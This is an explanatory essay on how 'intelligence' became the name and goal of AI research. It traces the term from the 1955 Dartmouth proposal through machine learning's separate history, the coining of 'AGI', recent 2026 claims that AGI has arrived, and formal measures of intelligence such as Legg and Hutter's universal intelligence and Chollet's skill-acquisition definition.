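# Intelligence as the Goal of Data-Driven AI Research, and What the Word Hides

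## How "intelligence" became the name and the goal of the field

Artificial intelligence, or AI, is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do what people use their minds for, such as understanding speech, proving theorems or drafting a letter. Engineers build most of today's systems by fitting them to enormous collections of text, images and recordings, and write few of the rules themselves. "Intelligence" is both the field's name and its goal. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley and at Inria in Paris, wrote in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) that the word has become a "North Star" for the people developing the technology, a single distant goal that guides their next steps and by which they judge their progress. They take human thought as their baseline. Jordan thinks this is a poor goal because so much of human intelligence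 comes from society and culture.

Jordan is referring to machine learning, a set of methods that determine a program's behaviour by fitting it to data, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote out the rules. The historian Thomas Haigh describes an early example in *Between the Booms* (2024). In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, numbers that set how much each input counts, and these drove eight outputs. As the machine worked through sample images, it adjusted its weights until the outputs fitted the samples. Those samples were its training data, the term for the text, images, recordings or human judgements that engineers fit a model to.

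A large language model belongs to the same family, and its training data is human writing. During training, the model guesses the next word of a passage, and the training program changes the weights slightly to make the word the author wrote more likely next time. Developers repeat this over vast quantities of text, then adjust the model further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. They compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

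"Learning" and "intelligence" are both words borrowed from people and animals. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that such borrowing highlights some features of a thing and hides others. Their best-known example is talking about argument as war, as when we attack positions, defend claims, and win or lose. Someone who thinks of argument this way sees the contest and easily misses the cooperation between two people who give each other their time in order to be understood.

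Computing is full of older borrowings. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described the design on which modern computers are based, calling its logic elements "neurons", its main parts "organs" and its store "memory". Only "memory" caught on with the public. The word draws attention to keeping and recalling, and away from the ways a computer's store differs from ours. Human recollections fade and shift, while a computer's store returns exactly the number stored at an address. Hardly anyone is misled, because people have long since stopped hearing the word as a metaphor.

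"Intelligence" is still a live metaphor when applied to a program. We know intelligence mainly from individual people and think of it as something a person has more or less of, so a speaker who applies the word to a program tends to picture one agent with a certain amount of ability. That picture leaves out the many people who wrote the training data and the setting in which others use the program. Jordan says it would be just as valid to compare a language model to a culture. Every metaphor is selective, so these omissions don't make the word false. Whether it is a good choice depends on what the people using it need to see.

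### A name for a summer project

Haigh's column *Conjoined Twins* (2023) describes how enthusiasts called ordinary computers "thinking machines" for some years before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. By his loose definition, a mechanical brain was anything that handled information, moved it between its parts and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper-tape readers.

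The background to this was cybernetics, the postwar study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals. One line of thinking in the field was that if neurons and electrical switches both work as on-off elements, a computer running any program does what a brain does, in a simpler way. Haigh argues that AI began as a retreat from this position. Its founders reserved the word "thought" for things that were hard to program, such as learning, forming concepts and using language, and did not apply it to a payroll calculation.

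That list comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), signed by John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky of Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They asked for money to bring ten researchers together for two months in the summer of 1956. The plan rested on the conjecture that every aspect of learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

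The four proposers listed seven topics, among them language, abstraction, self-improvement and creativity. The third, "neuron nets", was the question of how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. They defined the goal by comparison with people, since machines were to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these problems in a single summer.

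The summer meeting was a disappointment. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500. Some invited guests never came, most of the others stayed briefly, and nobody did any real joint work. Only two groups had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play checkers. McCarthy concluded that the meeting mattered chiefly because it named the subject.

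McCarthy had picked the name with some care. He and Shannon had just edited a volume of papers, and Shannon had insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, to avoid seeming arrogant. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase "artificial intelligence" somewhere, though nobody has found an earlier use. In a talk titled *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, Haigh quotes a second motive from McCarthy's later writing. The new name let him avoid cybernetics, and with it the choice between accepting its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru and having to argue with him.

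Not everyone at Dartmouth liked the name "artificial intelligence". Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, reproduces passages on the quarrel from two standard histories, by Margaret Boden and Pamela McCorduck. The rival names included cybernetics, automata studies, machine intelligence and "complex information processing". Newell and Simon preferred the last, their own term, and kept using it for some years.

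McCarthy believed his name for the field won because people came to see the value of having it state the long-term goal. As evidence he recalled the spring of 1958, when he and Minsky told Jerry Wiesner at MIT that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory and met enthusiasm instead of a blank stare. This is first-hand testimony, but McCarthy was explaining the success of his own term three decades later, and he warned that he had interviewed nobody and looked at no documents.

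Haigh's explanation is less flattering and better documented. He argues that researchers at a few elite institutions used "AI" to tie their work to lofty goals, win research money and strengthen their position within the new discipline of computer science. The strategy worked, as McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon were four of the eleven people who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in its first decade, and they founded the leading laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Artzi, a computer scientist, looked for nefarious motives behind the name and found only the usual academic marketing and marking of territory. The two explanations are compatible, because a stated goal is easier to sell than a method and the name McCarthy chose included a goal.

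### Statistics under other names

Once established, the name came to cover much less than the proposal had. By Newell's own account, the four laureates defined AI around the manipulation of symbols. The theorem prover by Newell, Simon and Shaw, for example, treated a proof as a tree in which each branch was a possible next step. It used rules of thumb, all supplied by the programmers, to cut off unpromising branches before the tree grew unmanageable.

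Neural networks, the descendants of the proposal's "neuron nets", fell out of favour. Minsky had built one as a young researcher, but in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book showing how few patterns a network with a single layer of weights could recognise. Haigh finds that AI textbooks had dropped the subject by the 1980s.

Whether work counted as AI often depended on who had done it. In 1968 a team programming a robot at the Stanford Research Institute published a method for finding the shortest route between two points, and its three inventors became well-known AI researchers. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method, but nobody called it AI. A technique could also lose the label after it succeeded. Later theorem provers far outdid the original one, but their builders did not claim that they mirrored human reasoning or present them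 as AI.

People who wanted machines to learn from data mostly worked elsewhere, under other names. Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, coined "machine learning" in 1959. According to Jordan, researchers in operations research, control theory and statistics later adopted the phrase and brought their own mathematics. Others called their subject pattern recognition. Haigh cites work by the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who holds that pattern recognition was always a largely separate community, with much of its research done in engineering schools.

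The clearest case is speech recognition at IBM in the 1970s. AI researchers then assumed that a machine would need a great deal of knowledge about the world to understand a sentence. "Time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" have the same form, and only someone who knows that fruit flies exist and time flies do not can tell that their grammar differs. Fred Jelinek's group avoided this problem by estimating from large amounts of English text how likely each word was to follow another. Their system used those probabilities to choose among the words a sound might stand for.

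The text was hard to find, and the best source turned out to be 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust suit. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe took a night to process each sentence. ARPA, the US defence research agency, had classed its own speech programme as AI, but IBM did not think of Jelinek's work that way.

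Neural networks also came back from outside mainstream AI. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published a method for training networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed, so that every weight can be changed in the direction that reduces the error. Bell Labs used the method to recognise handwritten digits, with samples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 its system went into commercial machines for reading cheques. Over roughly the same years AI was in decline, and attendance at its conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

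The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has said that "artificial intelligence" was a poor choice of words in the 1950s and that "applied statistics" would have been the right term. Haigh replies that "applied statistics" describes the field as it is now. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the dominant approaches to AI owed nothing to statistics, and most people who did use statistics did not want to call their work AI.

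### The old name comes back

During the 2010s, networks with many layers, known as "deep learning", began to exceed expectations in one application after another, and the people building them started to call their work artificial intelligence. Jordan argues that language models brought the old phrase back to prominence because their fluent output looks as if it comes from a human-like being. This cannot be the full explanation, because the phrase was already becoming more common before there were capable chatbots.

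Katz (2017) argued in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* that large technology companies had relabelled the analysis of big data, a business they were already in, as "AI". Part of the evidence was a count of the phrases "big data" and "artificial intelligence" in the press and in academic sources from 1980 to 2016. Mentions of AI rose in the late 2000s and most sharply in 2013, and they began to peak only after "big data" had become popular.

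In a second count, the share of papers mentioning artificial intelligence at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. Katz also listed eleven academics whom Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Uber and Twitter had recruited to head AI laboratories. All had published at NIPS, and Hinton had the most papers there, with 58. The companies had little interest in traditional areas of AI, such as representing knowledge in symbols.

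The strongest part of the case is the list of recruits, which shows companies putting the AI name on laboratories run by people who had made their careers in machine learning. It does not show that the companies started the trend, because most of those appointments came after 2010 and the rise at NIPS began in the 2000s. A count of mentions also combines passing references with claims to be doing AI. Katz also argued that confusion about AI's powers serves as a pretext for measuring more of human life and for familiar free-market policies, a political reading that word counts cannot confirm or refute.

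Haigh writes in notes on his *AI History Project* that he found very little technical continuity in what people have called AI since the 1950s, so he decided to treat the name as a brand. He does not mean this as an insult, because he thinks all academic disciplines are brands in some sense. Companies can sell very different products under the same brand over time, and buyers may assume from the brand that a product has certain qualities without checking.

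*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) compares early AI with today's. Both eras have had great hype, demand for the fastest computers and a loose connection to human thought. Almost everything else has changed. Programmers used to write the rules, whereas systems now train themselves on masses of data. Most of the money used to come from governments and now comes from investors.

Sellers of business computing normally drop a name once the products sold under it have disappointed. "Electronic data processing" gave way to "management information systems", and later came "knowledge management". AI had disappointed for longer than any of them. In 1960 Simon predicted that within 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in an organisation. Yet in the 2010s the computing industry gave the old name "AI" to a new technology. Haigh finds this remarkable because the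 industry normally gives new names to old technologies. He argues that decades of films and novels had taught the public what an artificial intelligence was, whereas "large language model" meant nothing to them.

He says he is "convinced" of this, and it is plausible, but the column contains no survey or record of a company's decision to support it. Artzi adds a related observation from the historian Stephanie Dick, author of *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that machine learning researchers did not willingly adopt the name. It came from outside, through funding initiatives and public communication, which fits either account. Katz and Haigh agree, on good evidence, that the label moved from one technology to another. It remains open whether company strategy or public imagination did more to move it, and a company choosing a label would naturally choose one the public already knew.

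Both may overstate the break. The 1955 proposal included neuron nets, and Haigh himself notes that Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the four men people now remember as the founders. On that view, the name again describes work it covered at the start. The field still aims to build intelligent machines, but it no longer relies on the founders' conjecture that this could be done by describing the features of intelligence precisely. The makers of language models have given no such description. They fitted a very large network to text and found that it could use language.

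Haigh's assessment of language models in his 2025 column is now dated. He called them "engines of bullshit" and showed ChatGPT failing small variations on a famous probability puzzle. By September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Haigh's history does not depend on his assessment of the models, because it concerns how a name moved between technologies.

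### From "Real AI" to the "AGI era"

By the late 1970s, the ambition to build human-like minds had faded even from textbooks, one of which gave the field's first aim as making computers more useful. Most researchers avoided talk of such minds, but a small group missed the old ambition. Ben Goertzel, who wanted machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, recalls that in the lean 1990s anyone who talked about "real thinking machines" was considered "a nutcase". The group adopted the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People define it differently, but they usually mean AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks.

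Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* traces the term to a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Its provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book's publication to 2005, while IBM's account of the term gives 2007. Goertzel learned only afterwards that Gubrud had used the same three words in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, to warn that such systems, together with molecular manufacturing, would change warfare far more than the Pentagon expected.

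Goertzel acknowledged that the name had weaknesses, since no real system will ever be completely general, and "intelligence" is so poorly defined that Legg and a co-author had collected more than seventy definitions of it. Its advantages were that it was close to "AI" and that it recalled the "g factor", or general factor, from psychology. This single statistical quantity accounts for much of why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The new term therefore carried over from intelligence testing the idea that ability is fundamentally one quantity, which the 1955 proposal had never stated.

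Legg later co-founded DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. Katz reproduces slides in which DeepMind states its mission as solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else. Other companies soon adopted similar goals. Haigh credits Legg with popularising AGI, and sees it as a revival of the early dream that AI researchers had gradually distanced themselves from. By 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected general-purpose superhuman intelligence within four or five years, and Elon Musk expected it within one or two.

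On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. In its official material, OpenAI kept to the older word, "intelligence". It promised "a new generation of intelligence" on the launch page, and five days later Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach* on OpenAI's site, described Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI,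 was less guarded and wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived", as ACS reported in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

Neither Brockman nor Huang said what would count as AGI. The AGI Society (2026) criticized this omission in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* and turned to tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on one that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Using these scores to answer yes or no would first require deciding which setup is fair.

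The meaning of "AGI" had also shifted. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a report for *Scientific American*, found that many people now use it for what the pioneers called superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes how broad a system's abilities are from how strong they are, which this usage conflates. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were clumsy but general, so by this standard AGI arrived with them, years before Astra.

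Joscha Bach, another of the pioneers, thinks today's systems still fall short because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the whole internet first. Goertzel gets more done with Astra, but he says that it does nothing he could not do himself more slowly, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

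## The case for general intelligence as the goal

People who defend this goal mostly argue that, unlike a machine built only to read cheques, a general problem-solver could be applied to cheques, proteins or contract law, and to problems nobody had in mind when the work began. DeepMind's slogan about solving intelligence first and everything else afterwards is a short version of this argument. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has said that AGI should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) criticise that definition and several rivals in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

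One rival definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't depend on how the systems work internally, and someone who has never heard of a benchmark could roughly tell whether it had been met. Testing for it is harder. Goldfeder and colleagues object that an evaluator would have to compare machines with people on a list of jobs that keeps growing. Their objection is fair if the definition is used for measurement, but weaker if it is read as a statement of what OpenAI wants to bring about.

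Sam Altman made the economic case in a short essay, *Three Observations* (2025). He claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. He adds that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He also argues that the social and economic value of a linear rise in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

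The claim about prices has the best support. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to thirteen a year since 2023. To be cautious, they assume that the underlying cost of computing falls only fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call this prospect "cognitive industrialization" and think it would follow even if the best models stopped improving. This is a good argument for building general-purpose models, but it gives little support to pressing on to AGI, because it doesn't depend on the best models improving.

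That further step depends on the claim about value, for which Altman offers no measurement. If each increase in intelligence costs many times as much as the last, the increases are worth pursuing only as long as their value grows about as fast as their cost.

### Keeping general methods alive

Defenders also credit the goal with sustaining work on general methods when narrow ones were more profitable. A company that sells translation software has good reason to tune its system to translation, while only someone who wants a machine that can learn anything has a reason to persist with methods that do many things badly. Goertzel's circle did so through the 1990s with few results. DeepMind, a better example, reported in 2015 that a single program design had learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. There was no market for a machine that played *Breakout*, but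 the program was an achievement because nobody had to redesign it for each game.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computing power beat, in the long run, methods that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. Genewein and colleagues accept this but add that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every real domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

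The field's history weakens this argument, though. Jelinek's speech recogniser at IBM and the Bell Labs cheque reader both learned from data, and both were built for narrow tasks. The method that revived neural networks came from outside mainstream AI. The goal of general intelligence deserves more credit for progress in the 2010s, when DeepMind and OpenAI spent heavily on general systems before they had much to sell. Nobody knows whether companies with some other aim would have built the same models a few years later.

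### A measure for any agent

A goal can guide a field only if people can tell which of two systems is closer to it. In DeepMind's early days, Shane Legg and Joel Veness argued in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would have no reliable way to measure progress. They wanted a practical test based on a definition that Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, had developed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

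Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began by looking for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. From this they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, then sees the coins and wins money if the guess was right. Always guessing one head works well with fair coins. A better agent changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. An agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

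To get a single number, Legg and Hutter took every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they could not give each the same weight. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

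They measured simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has a high one. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment's weight is 2^(−K). If V is the agent's expected score in an environment, its universal intelligence is the sum, over all environments, of

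2^(−K) × V

Suppose there were only two environments, one with K = 3 and the other with K = 5.

| | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment (K = 3) | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second environment (K = 5) | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.106 | 0.094 |

Agent A scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or 0.106, and agent B scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32, or 0.094. A scores higher because it does better in the simpler environment, which counts four times as much. With a plain average, B would score higher, 0.75 to 0.5.

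Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on the same measure, because chess takes a comparatively long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher. They did not know how a person would score, but they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain deals with the particular senses that humans have. Their definition of the goal is one of the few that do not use the human mind as the standard.

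AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, updates the probability of each as observations come in, and picks the action with the best expected outcome. No computer can run AIXI. K can't be calculated exactly either, so a test would have to sample environments and estimate the score.

### Who chooses the reference machine

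K also depends on the language of the programs. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another might need thousands. Formally, this choice of language is a choice of reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

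Swapping the two K values, a change of two bits each, is enough to reverse the result above. With K = 5 for the first environment and K = 3 for the second, A's total falls to 0.050 and B's rises to 0.141, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof uses an environment that gives normal rewards as long as the player behaves exactly like the chosen agent, and no further reward once it deviates. On a suitable machine, this environment has such a short program that it outweighs nearly all others. By similar means, they built versions of AIXI that score close to the minimum. The measure is therefore not neutral, because whoever picks the machine decides which environments count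 as simple, much as the writers of an IQ test decide how many verbal and spatial puzzles to include.

Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, and they proposed using only simple machines. They found that the order of their own example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices, and they expected little effect on highly capable agents that do well across many environments. An agent that outscores another in every environment does stay ahead, whichever machine sets the weights. But with real systems, each agent is usually better at something, so the ranking can depend on the machine, and nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translator to and from some agreed machine, but pointed out that people would then have to agree on that machine.

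Other papers also object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet those with a K of 100 or less determine almost all of the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The 2026 DeepMind report, which Legg and Hutter wrote with 12 colleagues, makes a more modest claim for the score. Genewein and colleagues use it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AIXI at the far end, rather than applying it literally. For anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest giving more weight to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the score more useful, but it would also make humans the standard again.

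### Levels and percentages

Developers who want to rate an actual model need a cruder measure. Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which sorts systems by breadth, as narrow or general, and by how well they perform compared with people, regardless of the process behind the results. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

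A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise its rating. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, are rated Virtuoso but narrow. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the scheme as rating the chatbots of about 2024 general but only Emerging. They consider its two categories of breadth, narrow and general, too few and propose five. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for the Competent level, which means median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system to reach that level to be superhuman at many of those tasks already.

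*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores machines as a percentage. Its more than thirty authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus. The paper requires AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrow ones. The paper adapts human tests to check a machine on each narrow ability, and ten broad abilities count for 10% of the score each.

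| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

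The models scored zero for storage because they had no lasting way to learn from experience, whereas a person who starts a new job remembers on Tuesday what happened on Monday. Developers worked around this by giving the model long records to reread, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as an inefficient workaround that hides the gap. Because a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, they warn against relying on the total and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Different weights could reverse the ranking of two uneven models, which is a plainer form of the difficulty with the reference machine. Whether any total makes sense depends on whether machine abilities rise and fall together, as human abilities tend to.

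*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for its tested foundations and for specifying whom the machine has to match. It also finds that the definition leaves open whether success under careful prompting is enough, a gap that matters in practice. DeepMind has since moved in the same direction. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), its follow-up to the levels, proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

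### The claim that it is already here

Some who hold this view think it is too late to measure progress toward general intelligence because AI has already achieved it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued this in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). Their evidence was that one language model could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and, increasingly, handle images and sound as well as text. They thought it especially important that a model could pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without having been trained for it. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although almost any later computer outdoes it. In the same way, they argued, language models can be the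 first examples of general intelligence despite their many failures.

A group of Microsoft researchers had made a similar claim about the same generation of models in 2023, when they called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, renewed the case in *Nature* in 2026 with *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They drop from the definition of general intelligence any requirement that no individual person meets. People count as generally intelligent although they make mistakes and know nothing about most subjects, so a machine need not be perfect or know every subject. It also need not think as we do or surpass the best of us. That leaves breadth across many domains with reasonable depth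 in each. We infer that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues argue that the same inference now applies to language models.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, reply that language alone is not enough. They cite a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. They also deny that human intelligence is general at all, an objection that François Chollet shares in part. Hassabis and Elon Musk answer that the brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Their answer describes an idealised brain, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues are talking about actual brains, which have limited time, memory and data.

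Nguyen, also at Google DeepMind, thinks people disagree about current models because they use one word for performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency. That explains much of the disagreement, since a model can do very well on one of these and badly on another. Chen and colleagues have a good case if the standard is an ordinary person answering questions, but a weaker one if it includes physical tasks such as kitchen work.

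Achieving AGI would also leave the field without a goal. If AGI arrived in 2023, researchers can no longer use it to decide what to build next. Genewein and colleagues look further ahead, to artificial superintelligence. At minimum, they imagine a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

### Mathematics from a single model

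The best recent evidence for this view comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

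IBM's engineers built Deep Blue for one game, whereas here one model took on thousands of different problems, most with little human input beyond the question. Jobs that once required separate expert projects became a single batch, as we would expect from the argument from leverage. Genewein and colleagues list the release among other recent feats, such as a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Because these feats come from several systems, they are better evidence of what AI as a whole can do than of any one model's breadth.

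The October results are hard to place on the scales that defenders of the goal have proposed. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so even 722 new manuscripts would not raise its mathematics score. Excelling in one subject also counts for little on the levels of AGI, because a general system has to reach the required level on most tasks. Defenders can answer that the planning and abstraction needed to find a proof should carry over to other work. Testing that would require giving the same model thousands of problems from law, medicine or engineering, where answers are much harder to check.

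## The case for speed of learning as the goal

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence lies in how a system acquires its abilities, so it should not be measured by the problems the system can already solve. He shared the field's ambition. He wanted a definition of intelligence that could serve as a "North Star", the phrase Jordan later used as a criticism, and he thought that researchers who lacked one had been following unspoken definitions for decades.

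### How developers buy skill

In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities people need to play chess, among them planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. He expected a machine to need them too. Deep Blue won without most of them, and its builders learned little about human thought from it.

Chollet argues that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence only in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. Deep Blue's engineers did the learning and built the results into the program. Chollet uses the same argument to answer the complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. If intelligence is the process of acquiring skills, no single skill can prove that a machine has it.

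Developers can make a program more skilled without making it better at learning, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data it could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for the next one. He thought the celebrated systems of the time worked more like this than their makers admitted. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game *Dota 2* after 45,000 years' worth of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the system's public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

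### Skill for a given amount of experience

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn the same unfamiliar card game until each wins 60% of its games against the same opponent. One needs 100 practice games and the other 100,000. A benchmark that records only final skill gives them the same score, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it practiced.

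In the formal version, each task contributes the skill that the system reaches, multiplied by the value people place on that skill and by

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

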